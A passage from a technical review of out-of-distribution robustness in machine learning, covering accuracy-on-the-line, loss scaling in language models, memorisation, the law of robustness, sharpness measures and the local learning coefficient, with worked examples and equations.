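The line has important exceptions. Miller and colleagues found one when they tested tumour-detection models on tissue images from a new hospital. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. On wildlife camera photographs from new locations, $R^2$ was only 0.536 for models without pretraining.

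In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the trend also breaks down for some artificial changes to images. They tested CIFAR-10 networks after removing 50% to 95% of the weights. With the most conventional way of choosing which weights to remove, ID accuracy explained 96% of the variation in accuracy on images with altered brightness, but only 16% on images with random pixel noise. They concluded that no known measure, including ID accuracy, consistently explains OOD robustness best.

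The way a test is built can also change how accuracy under distribution shift relates to accuracy on the original distribution. One test used by Taori and colleagues consists of photographs chosen because a particular network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified them. Models less accurate than that network did little better than chance on these photographs, while accuracy rose steeply among more accurate models. Someone who compared a small model with a large one on this test alone might conclude that size brings a sudden gain in robustness, when the jump comes from how the photographs were chosen.

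### Loss-to-loss scaling in language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for a similar pattern in language models. They used loss instead of accuracy, and compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on test tasks such as commonsense and science questions. The test loss measured how improbable the model found the correct answer. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and found that the two losses generally follow a shifted power law:

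$$L_{test} \approx K\,(L_{text} - E_{text})^{\kappa} + E_{test}.$$

The two $E$ terms are the lowest losses a model could reach on each kind of data after training on a given text collection. The researchers estimated these first, then fitted $K$ and $\kappa$, which set the scale and curvature of the relation.

They then changed one part of the training setup at a time to see whether the curve moved. Changing the training text moved it substantially, while changing the architecture or the tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) moved it slightly. Changing the model size, the length of text the model could process at once or the optimiser settings had a negligible effect.

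In one of their comparisons, two models with the same Llama architecture and 417 million parameters both averaged a loss of 3.58 on general text. On the test tasks, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, averaged 4.04, while the model trained on C4, a broader web collection, averaged 4.78. The difference due to the training text was 0.74.

Replacing Llama with Mamba, a very different architecture of almost the same size, changed the average test loss by 0.16 for FineWeb-Edu and 0.03 for C4. With C4, a smaller Llama model with 365 million parameters had a higher loss on both general text (3.67) and the test tasks (4.92), which is consistent with movement along a curve relating the two losses.

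This is evidence that larger language models are little or no more robust than their lower loss on general text predicts, at least when the shift is from general text to test questions. The evidence does not cover every shift, because the study had no matched pairs of ID and OOD test sets and used standard benchmarks rather than attacks or inputs chosen for being improbable. Mayilvahanan and colleagues consider an effect at larger sizes unlikely but do not rule it out.

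### Why extra parameters can hurt or help

A network can use extra parameters to store exceptions, which can increase its reliance on a shortcut. It can also use them to represent more of the true rule, which can make it more accurate after a covariate shift. Two small linear models show how each effect can arise.

In the first model, the label is 1 or −1. A shortcut feature equals the label on all but ten training examples, the exceptions, where it has the opposite sign. A core feature always equals 0.2 times the label. Each exception also has $m$ private features, which equal 1 on that example and 0 on all others, so the model can use their weights to memorise it. Suppose training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that make the output equal the label on every training example.

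Let $u$ be the part of this output that comes from the shortcut on an ordinary example. The core feature supplies the other $1-u$, which takes a weight of $(1-u)/0.2$. On an exception the shortcut pushes the wrong way, so the two features together give $1-2u$ and storage has to supply the missing $2u$. Spreading that over $m$ private features takes a weight of $2u/m$ on each. The sum of squares is

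$$u^2 + 25(1-u)^2 + \frac{40u^2}{m},$$

and it is smallest when $u = 25/(26 + 40/m)$.

With one private feature per exception, $u$ is 0.38. A new exception, for which the model has stored nothing, then gets an output of $1-2u = 0.24$ in the direction of its label, so the model classifies it correctly. With four private features per exception, $u$ rises to 0.69 and the output falls to −0.39, so the model misclassifies it. Both versions fit all the training data, but the second has 42 weights instead of 12, and the extra storage makes it easier to rely on the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. If exceptions become common after a shift, the larger version misclassifies the new ones.

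In the second model, the label is $x_1 + x_2$ plus random noise with a variance of 0.1. During training, $x_1$ has a variance of 1 and $x_2$ has a variance of 0.01. After the shift, both have a variance of 1. A model with a single weight, on $x_1$, leaves out $x_2$, so its mean squared error (beyond the unavoidable noise) rises from 0.01 in training to 1 after the shift.

Adding a weight for $x_2$ solves this if there are enough data to estimate the weight. With $n$ examples, the mean squared error of that weight is about $0.1/(0.01n)$. For 1,000 examples this is 0.01, so the larger model's error after the shift is about a hundredth of the smaller model's. With 10 examples, the weight would be too inaccurate for the extra parameter to help.

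Extra parameters can therefore be harmful in one task and useful in another, even when the correct rule stays the same after both shifts. Their effect depends on whether the training data force the added weights to represent the rule or let them store exceptions.

Wrong labels in the training data create a similar problem, because a model that fits them must use some feature unrelated to the true rule. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy data together with such nuisance features can make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. The usual advice to pick the model with the highest ID accuracy is then wrong. They also proved a lower bound on the OOD error of a linear classifier, with conditions on the noise and the nuisance features under which the error is large.

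### Memorisation and model size

Larger networks do not always memorise more, even though they have more room to store examples. Lukasik and colleagues measured memorisation in image classifiers of different sizes using Feldman's score, which is the difference in accuracy on an example with and without training on it. They estimated the score by training each kind of network on 400 random subsets of the data, each containing 70% of the examples.

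On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the average score rose as networks grew from 8 to 20 layers, then fell slightly as they grew to 110. It rose at first because accuracy on examples in the training set increased faster than accuracy on examples left out. Beyond 20 layers, the networks already labelled nearly every training example correctly, while accuracy on the others kept rising, so the difference shrank. On ImageNet, where the networks never reached 100% accuracy on their training examples, the average score rose with size throughout.

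The average hides opposite changes in individual examples. As networks grew, more examples had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1. On CIFAR-100, if we ignore changes smaller than 0.1, the score stayed constant for 39.5% of the examples, rose for 29.8%, fell for 10.5% and rose then fell for 18.7%. A larger network can therefore generalise to some examples that a smaller one had to memorise, while memorising others more.

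Lukasik and colleagues also reduced memorisation without making the network smaller, by using distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger network's output probabilities instead of the original labels. Distillation lowered the small network's average memorisation score and raised its accuracy on examples outside the training set. So the number of parameters does not determine how much a network memorises. However, these tests used examples from the original data sets, so they did not measure whether less memorisation helps after a distribution shift.

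In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained small transformers on every addition and subtraction of two numbers from 0 to 9 except 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5, then tested each network ten times on each missing calculation. A second task was to memorise 50 facts about capital cities.

| Parameters (arithmetic version) | Correct on missing sums | Capital cities recalled |
|---|---|---|
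| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Only the smallest network solved the missing sums, and it was the only one that could not memorise the capitals. Barron and White argue that a network with too little capacity to store its training data has to find the structure in that data. When they trained networks on both tasks together, no network of any size solved the missing sums.

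But the smallest network had not learned arithmetic. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those it had trained on, it scored 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. It had filled in four gaps in a table of single-digit sums, but its success under that distribution shift did not carry over to longer numbers.

The comparison between sizes also needs caution because there were only four missing sums, and the researchers reported each network's best result during training on a test that included them. Reporting the best result favours a network that solves the sums only at some points in training. It is less likely to explain why the larger networks failed, although the one with 5,260 parameters briefly got a couple of the sums right early on. The researchers also trained the largest network with a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others. Training it for 1.5 million steps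 instead of 30,000 did not help, but that run used an even lower learning rate.

The three smaller networks shared training settings, so the difference between them is better evidence that size has an effect. The result still depends on the task and the training setup. Nanda and colleagues' transformer, trained on larger numbers with a different setup, first memorised its training pairs, then learned a rule that also worked on unseen pairs.

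### The law of robustness

There is a theoretical reason to want more parameters in a model that must be robust to small perturbations of its input. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) asked how large a model must be to fit noisy data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. If this constant is 2, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2.

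Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each with $d$ input values, and a model with $p$ parameters. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and include random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Fitting below the noise level means reaching a mean squared training error of at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$, which requires the model to fit some of the noise. The theorem states that, with high probability, any model in the class that does this has a Lipschitz constant of at least

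$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Omega$ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. To keep the Lipschitz constant from growing with the problem, the model needs on the order of $nd$ parameters. Merely fitting the examples takes about $n$.

The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a condition that holds for high-dimensional Gaussian data and some other distributions. Under this condition, the output of a smooth function is rarely far from its average:

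$$P\left(|f(x) - E[f]| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

for any bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$, where $c$ is a constant of the distribution.

A simplified version of the proof uses labels that are randomly 1 or −1. A smooth function cannot output both values often, so it outputs at least one of them with probability below roughly $\exp(-d/L^2)$. The chance that one fixed function matches all $n$ labels is at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $\exp(p)$ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about $\exp(p - nd/L^2)$, which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

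The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has $n = 60{,}000$ training images of $d = 784$ pixels, so $nd$ is about 47 million. Without the constants and the noise term, the bound is 28 for a model with 60,000 parameters, 15 for one with 200,000, 4 for one with 3 million and 1 for one with 47 million.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that $nd$ for MNIST lies between 1 million and 10 million, rather than the 47 million obtained by counting all 784 pixels as dimensions. They used an effective dimension between 15 and 150 because neighbouring pixels are related, so the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. They compared this estimate with an earlier experiment that trained networks of different sizes to resist adversarial perturbations. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call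 the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiment measured accuracy on test images, while the theorem is about training error and smoothness.

The constants matter for anyone who wants to apply the law to a real network. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version with every constant written out:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}}.$$

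Here $Q$ is the number of parameters multiplied by a logarithmic factor, plus a small term for the probability of failure. For 60,000 examples, 784 dimensions, 200,000 parameters and Gaussian inputs ($c = 1$), the theorem guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least about 0.015, even with $\varepsilon$ at its largest possible value of 1 and the logarithmic factor as small as the theorem allows. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true minimum may be much higher. As it stands, the theorem describes how the required number of parameters grows with the number of examples and their dimension, but not how many parameters a particular network needs.

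The law also does not imply that a large model will be smooth. Peter cites work by Bombari and others (2023) on a type of random-features model that stays non-robust however many parameters it has. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a smaller model can avoid the law's requirement if training stops before the model starts fitting noise.

A model can fit its training data smoothly without having learned a rule. To show that about $nd$ parameters are enough for a smooth fit, Bubeck and Sellke construct a lookup table, a function that stores every training input and its label. It outputs the stored label at each training input, and its output fades to zero within a distance of 1. This function fits the training data perfectly and has a low Lipschitz constant. For MNIST's dimensions, it stores 60,000 × 785, or about 47.1 million, numbers. If the inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere,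 a new input is almost certainly more than a distance of 1 from all of the training inputs, so the function outputs zero and is useless for prediction.

Bubeck and Sellke left the link between their law and robust generalisation, meaning performance on new inputs under small perturbations, as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address it by bounding the difference between training and test loss when an attacker can move each input by a distance of up to $\rho$. If $\hat R_0$ is the ordinary training loss and $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant, they show that this difference is at least

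$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat R_0} + L\rho\right)^2.$$

The attacker can change the output by at most $L\rho$, so the training loss under attack is at most $(L\rho)^2$. On new data, any model's expected squared error is at least the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

Suppose the noise variance is 0.04, the training loss is 0.01, the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the attacker can move inputs by 0.05. The training loss under attack is then at most $(0.1 + 0.05)^2 = 0.0225$, but the test loss is at least 0.04. A smooth model that fits noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

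More and colleagues also derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant without assuming isoperimetry. One grows like $n^{1/d}$, in line with an earlier result in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022). With 60,000 examples and 784 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.014, so it hardly grows with the data. Another bound covers only models with low loss under attack, and depends on how far the attacker can move the inputs. Neither bound depends directly on the number of parameters unless a further assumption is made about the data, such as isoperimetry.

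## Flat minima and smooth functions

The law of robustness concerns how much a model's output changes when its input changes. An older idea concerns how much the loss changes when the weights change. Training usually ends near a minimum, a setting of the weights from which no small step lowers the loss. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a little, and sharp if the loss rises quickly.

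The usual argument for flat minima is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, so the trained weights are no longer exactly at the minimum. Suppose the loss is $w^2$ for one network and $100w^2$ for another, and new data move both minima sideways by 0.1. The loss rises to 0.01 for the first network and to 1 for the second. But this argument may not hold under a distribution shift, which can move the surface much further or change its shape.

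### Measuring sharpness

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, compare many versions of sharpness. The worst-case version is the largest rise in the training loss $L$ when the weights $w$ change by some $\delta$ of limited size:

$$S(w) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w).$$

The average-case version uses random changes instead of the worst one. For tiny changes around a minimum, both versions depend on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The worst-case version depends on its largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the steepest direction), and the average-case version depends on its trace (the sum of the curvatures in all directions).

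Dinh and others pointed out in 2017 that this definition can assign different sharpness to the same function. For example, if a network with two weights outputs $uvx$ and the right output for $x = 1$ is 1, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$. The settings $u = v = 1$ and $u = 10$, $v = 0.1$ give the same function, but if each weight can change by 0.01, the loss rises to at most 0.0002 for the first setting and 0.005 for the second, which makes the second 25 times as sharp. The same problem arises in larger networks whenever multiplying one layer by a number and dividing the next layer by it leaves the output unchanged.

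Adaptive sharpness avoids this by letting each weight change in proportion to its own size. If $u$ and $v$ can each change by 1%, their product changes by at most 2.01% in both settings, so the sharpness is equal.

Another problem is that a classifier's sharpness can fall without any change in its answers. Once it gets every training example right, doubling all its outputs makes it more confident, which lowers both its loss and its sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing the outputs by their standard deviation.

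Even versions of sharpness without these flaws can disagree. The researchers studied a linear model in which each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the $|\beta_i|$ and its worst-case sharpness is the largest $|\beta_i|$. Coefficients of (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) have a sum of 1.6 and a maximum of 0.4, so the first model is flatter on average but sharper in the worst case. Average-case sharpness is the better guide if the true rule uses few features, and worst-case sharpness is better if it uses many, so choosing between them requires knowing something about the true rule.

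### From changed weights to changed inputs

A distribution shift changes the inputs and leaves the weights alone. To see why tolerance to changed weights might carry over, let the first layer compute $z = Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the weights and the input are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = g x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = W^{\top} g.$$

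The weight gradient has size $\lVert g\rVert\lVert x\rVert$. The input gradient has size at most $\lVert W\rVert\lVert g\rVert$, where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Together these give

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right\rVert \le \frac{\lVert W\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\right\rVert.$$

If the input has length 10, $\lVert W\rVert$ is 5, and the weight gradient is 0.02, the input gradient is at most 0.01. Moving the input by 0.1 then changes the loss by at most about 0.001.

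When the network fits an example perfectly, both gradients are zero and the curvature matters instead. The same steps show that the trace of the Hessian with respect to the input is at most $\lVert W\rVert^2/\lVert x\rVert^2$ times the trace with respect to $W$. A network at a flat minimum can therefore still be sensitive to its input if its first-layer weights are very large. Using the product of $\lVert W\rVert^2$ and the trace with respect to $W$ also removes the rescaling problem, since doubling $W$ and halving the next layer leaves this product unchanged.

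This argument covers only small changes to the input. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) use an exact identity in *Rényi Sharpness*, $W(x + \rho Ax) = (W + \rho WA)x$, where $A$ is a matrix that rotates or reflects the input. So changing the input by half its length has the same effect as changing $W$ by half its size. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sharpness in their ImageNet tests by changing each weight by at most 0.2%, and a sketch of a dog differs from a photograph of one by far more than that.

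The bound also holds in only one direction. $W^{\top}g$ can be much smaller than $\lVert W\rVert\lVert g\rVert$, so a sharp network need not be sensitive to its inputs. A network that is insensitive to small changes can still be wrong. The network that learned to tell 1s from 5s by colour could be very flat around its training images, but turning a red digit green is a large change, and flatness around those images doesn't limit how the network responds to it.

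### A bound for shifted data

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, turned the link between weights and inputs into a bound on OOD loss. They divide the space of possible examples into $K$ cells. Let $\epsilon$ be the most by which the model's loss on a training example can differ from its loss on any other example in the same cell. With $n$ training examples, $n$ target examples and no loss above $M$, the expected loss on the target is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

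$$L_T \le \hat L_S + M d + 2\epsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\hat L_S$ is the training loss, and $d$ is the sum over all cells of the absolute difference between a cell's share of the training examples and its share of the target examples. Examples that move within a cell do not affect $d$, because $\epsilon$ already covers them.

Suppose there are 100 cells and 100,000 examples, with $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. If the training loss is 0.02, $\epsilon$ is 0.03 and 5% of the examples move to other cells, then $d$ is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.29. If all the target examples fall in cells with no training examples, then $d$ is 2 and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, no matter how flat the minimum is.

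Sharpness enters through $\epsilon$. Zou and colleagues define it as $\kappa = \lVert w\rVert^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the squared length of the weight vector times the trace of the Hessian, which is the same kind of product as in the derivation above. They prove that a lower $\kappa$ gives a lower upper bound on $\epsilon$. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer in which the hidden weights are fixed at random values and only the output weights are trained.

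Smaller cells reduce $\epsilon$ but increase the last term of the bound. One of the paper's experiments used 500 examples and 1,000 cells, which makes the last term alone about five times the largest possible loss. The bound was tighter than an older one in that experiment, but by this formula it is too loose to predict how well a model will do.

Two other experiments compared sharpness with performance directly. In the first, the researchers fitted ridge regression to 50 points, then rotated the true weights to simulate a shift. Stronger penalties on large weights gave flatter minima and smaller rises in loss. But the same would happen if the penalty only made the model learn less of the old rule, as in Nguyen and colleagues' analysis of concept shift. In units of the squared length of the true weights, a model that learns a fraction $c$ of them has an error of $(1-c)^2$ before the shift,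 and rotating them by an angle $\alpha$ adds $2c(1-\cos\alpha)$. At 90 degrees, the error rises by 2 for a model that learned everything and by 1 for a model that learned half, which already had an error of 0.25 before the shift.

The second experiment used handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. Zou and colleagues trained small networks on five of the angles and tested them on the sixth, using four training methods with six random seeds each. When the unseen angle was one of the middle four, flatter networks tended to be more accurate on it. This is a mild shift, since the unseen angle lay between two familiar ones. The researchers also had to rescale sharpness before comparing training methods. They compared sharpness with OOD accuracy rather than effective robustness, so the flatter networks may just have been better classifiers overall.

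### Sharper minima with lower OOD error

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger networks and several kinds of shift. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If sharpness harmed robustness, $\tau$ between sharpness and OOD error would be positive.

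| Pool of models | What differed in training | Shifted test | Sharpness and OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Regularisation, data augmentation, learning rate | Artistic renditions, sketches, difficult photographs | Negative without output scaling; no useful ranking with it |
| 72 versions of CLIP, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training time, regularisation, augmentation | The same three sets | Consistently negative |
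| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | Sentence pairs that defeat common shortcuts | $\tau$ of 0.04 or less |
| 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation, a method that seeks flat minima | Corrupted images | No clear trend |

The learning rate could explain both the sharpness and the low OOD error, so the negative results do not mean that sharpness protects a network. CLIP had learned from a much larger and more varied data set before it was fine-tuned on ImageNet. A low learning rate preserved more of what it had learned, which helped on sketches and artistic renditions. Low learning rates also tend to lead to sharper minima.

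The BERT models are a cleaner test because they had the same training settings and nearly the same ID accuracy. Their OOD accuracy still varied, from 5% to 55% on one type of sentence pair. Sharpness did not separate the models with high OOD accuracy from those with low OOD accuracy, so this measure of complexity did not predict robustness to this shift.

Andriushchenko and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 networks to check whether transformers, large data sets or incomplete training had caused the failure. They tried 12 definitions of sharpness on networks with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had lower error on the ordinary test. Across all the ResNets, $\tau$ was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the outputs were scaled. For the vision transformers it was as low as −0.68. So sharpness can indicate test error within a narrow group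 of networks but can be misleading when groups are mixed.

One response is that sharpness measures the wrong feature of the loss surface. Zhang and colleagues argue that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is spread over different directions. If the Hessian of a layer has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, they first divide each by the total to get shares $p_i$, then calculate

$$S_\alpha = -\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}.$$

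The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight large eigenvalues get. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a layer with four equal curvatures of 1 scores −1.39, while a layer with curvatures of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 scores −0.72. The second layer counts as sharper although the total curvature is the same. Because the measure divides each eigenvalue by the total, it doesn't change when rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor. It also doesn't change when the loss becomes 100 times as steep in every direction, so it doesn't really measure how fast the loss rises.

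On image networks trained on three data sets, this measure correlated strongly with the gap between training and test loss. The researchers plotted the value of $\alpha$ that gave the highest correlation, which makes the result look stronger, although the shape of the eigenvalue spectrum correctly predicted which kind of $\alpha$ would work best in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the result is evidence against the criticism that sharpness fails to predict ID generalisation, but it does not change the OOD results.

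### Smoothness around the inputs

If the concern is changed inputs, it makes sense to measure sensitivity to inputs directly. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, by Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), does this with a measure now known as neighbourhood invariance. For each test input $x$, the researchers generate ten altered versions $x'$, for example by distorting an image or replacing words in a sentence. They then find the share of these versions that the model $f$ puts in the most common class:

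$$\mu(f,x) = \max_j P\left(f(x') = j\right).$$

If a model classifies nine versions of a photograph as "cat" and one as "dog", the score is 0.9. The model's overall score is the average of these scores over the test set. The calculation requires neither correct labels nor access to the weights.

Ng and colleagues tested the measure on 3,222 models and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. For image classifiers with the same training data, $\tau$ between the measure and OOD accuracy averaged 0.750, so the measure ranked about seven in eight pairs of models correctly. A rival method based on the models' confidence reached 0.542. Two norms of the weights had correlations near or below zero.

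They also used the score to predict OOD accuracy in percentage points, after fitting a line to models from other training domains. The predictions for image classifiers were off by about 4 points on average, with an $R^2$ of 0.892. For RoBERTa, a pretrained language model used to predict the star ratings of product reviews, $R^2$ was 0.972.

The choice of alterations makes a large difference. When the researchers erased patches of the images instead of applying a varied set of distortions, $\tau$ fell from 0.750 to 0.205. The measure also did worse on sentence pairs from clinical notes, which were far from the training data. The best $R^2$ there was 0.739 for RoBERTa and 0.213 for simpler networks without pretraining.

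A high score does not guarantee accuracy. A classifier that gives every input the same label scores a perfect 1. A network that relies on colour can also get a high score if none of the alterations change the colour.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) presents neighbourhood invariance as a complexity measure that still works under distribution shift where other methods fail. It argues that a model which ignores local changes is simpler because it has fewer input dimensions to handle. The results support the measure as a predictor, but it is calculated from the shifted inputs themselves, so an engineer needs a sample of them and cannot use it to compare models before the shift. The measure also predicted ID accuracy well, with a $\tau$ of 0.792 for the image classifiers, and Ng and colleagues did not test whether it adds predictive information once ID accuracy is known.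 They also did not compare it with sharpness.

### The local learning coefficient

The LLC describes flatness in a different way. Take a trained setting of the weights, $w^*$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. As $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, this volume follows the law

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

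where $c$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is the LLC and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) define $\lambda$ equivalently by how the volume changes when $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by a fixed fraction $a$:

$$\lambda = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\frac{\log\left(V(a\varepsilon)/V(\varepsilon)\right)}{\log a}.$$

In a regular model, the loss rises in every direction from the minimum. If the loss is the sum of the squares of $d$ parameters, the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ fill a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. With ten parameters, $\lambda$ is 5, and halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by 32.

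Neural networks are not regular, because many changes to their weights leave the loss unchanged. The volume law shows why Levine's example, the loss $a^2b^2$, has an LLC of 1/2 instead of the 1 that two regular parameters would give. When $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, the area with loss below $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 - \frac{1}{2}\log\varepsilon)$. The square root gives the LLC of 1/2, and the logarithm means that $m$ is 2.

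The LLC does not have the rescaling problem. The losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$ differ in sharpness by a factor of 100, but both have $\lambda = 1/2$, because steepness changes only the constant $c$. The two settings of the network $uvx$ also have the same LLC. The LLC describes how fast a valley narrows towards the bottom, not how wide it is, although a low LLC is often pictured as a broad valley.

Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They draw settings near $w^*$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-n\beta L_n(w))$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The estimate is

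$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathrm{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right).$$

This follows from the volume law. If we ignore the logarithm, the probability of a sample with excess loss $t$ is proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta t}$, a distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$. If $n\beta$ is 1,000 and the samples average 0.005 above the trained loss, the estimate of $\lambda$ is 5. The samples have to stay near $w^*$, since those from another valley would describe a different solution.

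### The case for the LLC

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models that are not regular. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which the learner gives each setting of the weights a probability instead of choosing just one. For a region around a solution $u$, the negative logarithm of its total weight is approximately

$$n\,\ell_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n,$$

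where $\ell_n(u)$ is the average loss. The lower this number, the more probable the region. As in a two-part code, one term measures the errors and the other the complexity, but here the complexity cost also grows slowly with the amount of data. In this setting the LLC is the right measure of complexity in a precise sense, because no other property of the solution matters as much to the learner once the loss is fixed and $n$ is large.

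A Bayesian learner can therefore prefer a simpler solution that fits the data less well. Suppose the simpler solution's LLC is lower by 20 and its loss is higher by 0.01. The simpler solution is more probable until $n/\log n$ reaches $20/0.01 = 2{,}000$, at about 19,800 examples.

*You Are What You Eat* argues that this matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a model that follows them accurately may be complex. A rule that gives acceptable behaviour on most training examples could be much simpler, and training might settle on it even if the intended behaviour has the lowest loss. On this argument, a low LLC can be a warning sign, because the simpler solution fails in unusual cases.

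The paper also cites a case where the simpler solution generalises better. Carroll and others (2025) studied transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The transformers first approached a generalising solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one. The Bayesian theory predicts this order as data accumulate, if the memorising solution fits the training data better.

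Real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, so the Bayesian result may not apply to them. Hennick and De Baerdemacker model the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, where the LLC affects how easily the weights can move. They conclude that SGD ends up at each solution with roughly its Bayesian probability, adjusted for which solutions it can reach. They assume that training uses large batches and has run for a long time.

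### The dispute over what it measures

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a forum post, Joar Skalse argues that a function with a low LLC need not be simple. His example is a polynomial with 15 parameters. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of $x$ is the product of two others, and so on up to the coefficient of $x^4$, which is the product of five. He claims that this model is biased towards a complicated polynomial over a simpler one that fits equally well, because more parameters can change without altering the complicated polynomial.

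Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote *You Are What You Eat*, replied that he was not sure which polynomial had the lower LLC. The LLCs are equal when the inputs cover a range of values. Each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2, whether it is one parameter or a product of several, so every polynomial in the model has an LLC of 5/2.

A one-parameter model shows that Skalse's general point is still correct. Let $f(x) = x^4 + w^2(1-x^4)$, which equals $x^4$ when $w = 0$ and the constant 1 when $w = 1$. If the true function is $x^4$, the squared error near $w = 0$ is proportional to $w^4$, so the LLC is 1/4. If the true function is the constant, the squared error near $w = 1$ is roughly proportional to $(w-1)^2$, so the LLC is 1/2. The function $x^4$ has the lower LLC and so counts as simpler, although most people would call the constant simpler.

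Murfet accepts that the LLC and the length of the shortest program for a function are different quantities. He describes the LLC as how much information it takes to refine weights that are already almost right, which depends on the network's design as well as on the function. He also agrees that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse thinks that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. They still disagree mainly about how much the theory can explain without further assumptions about which functions a network's weights tend to produce.

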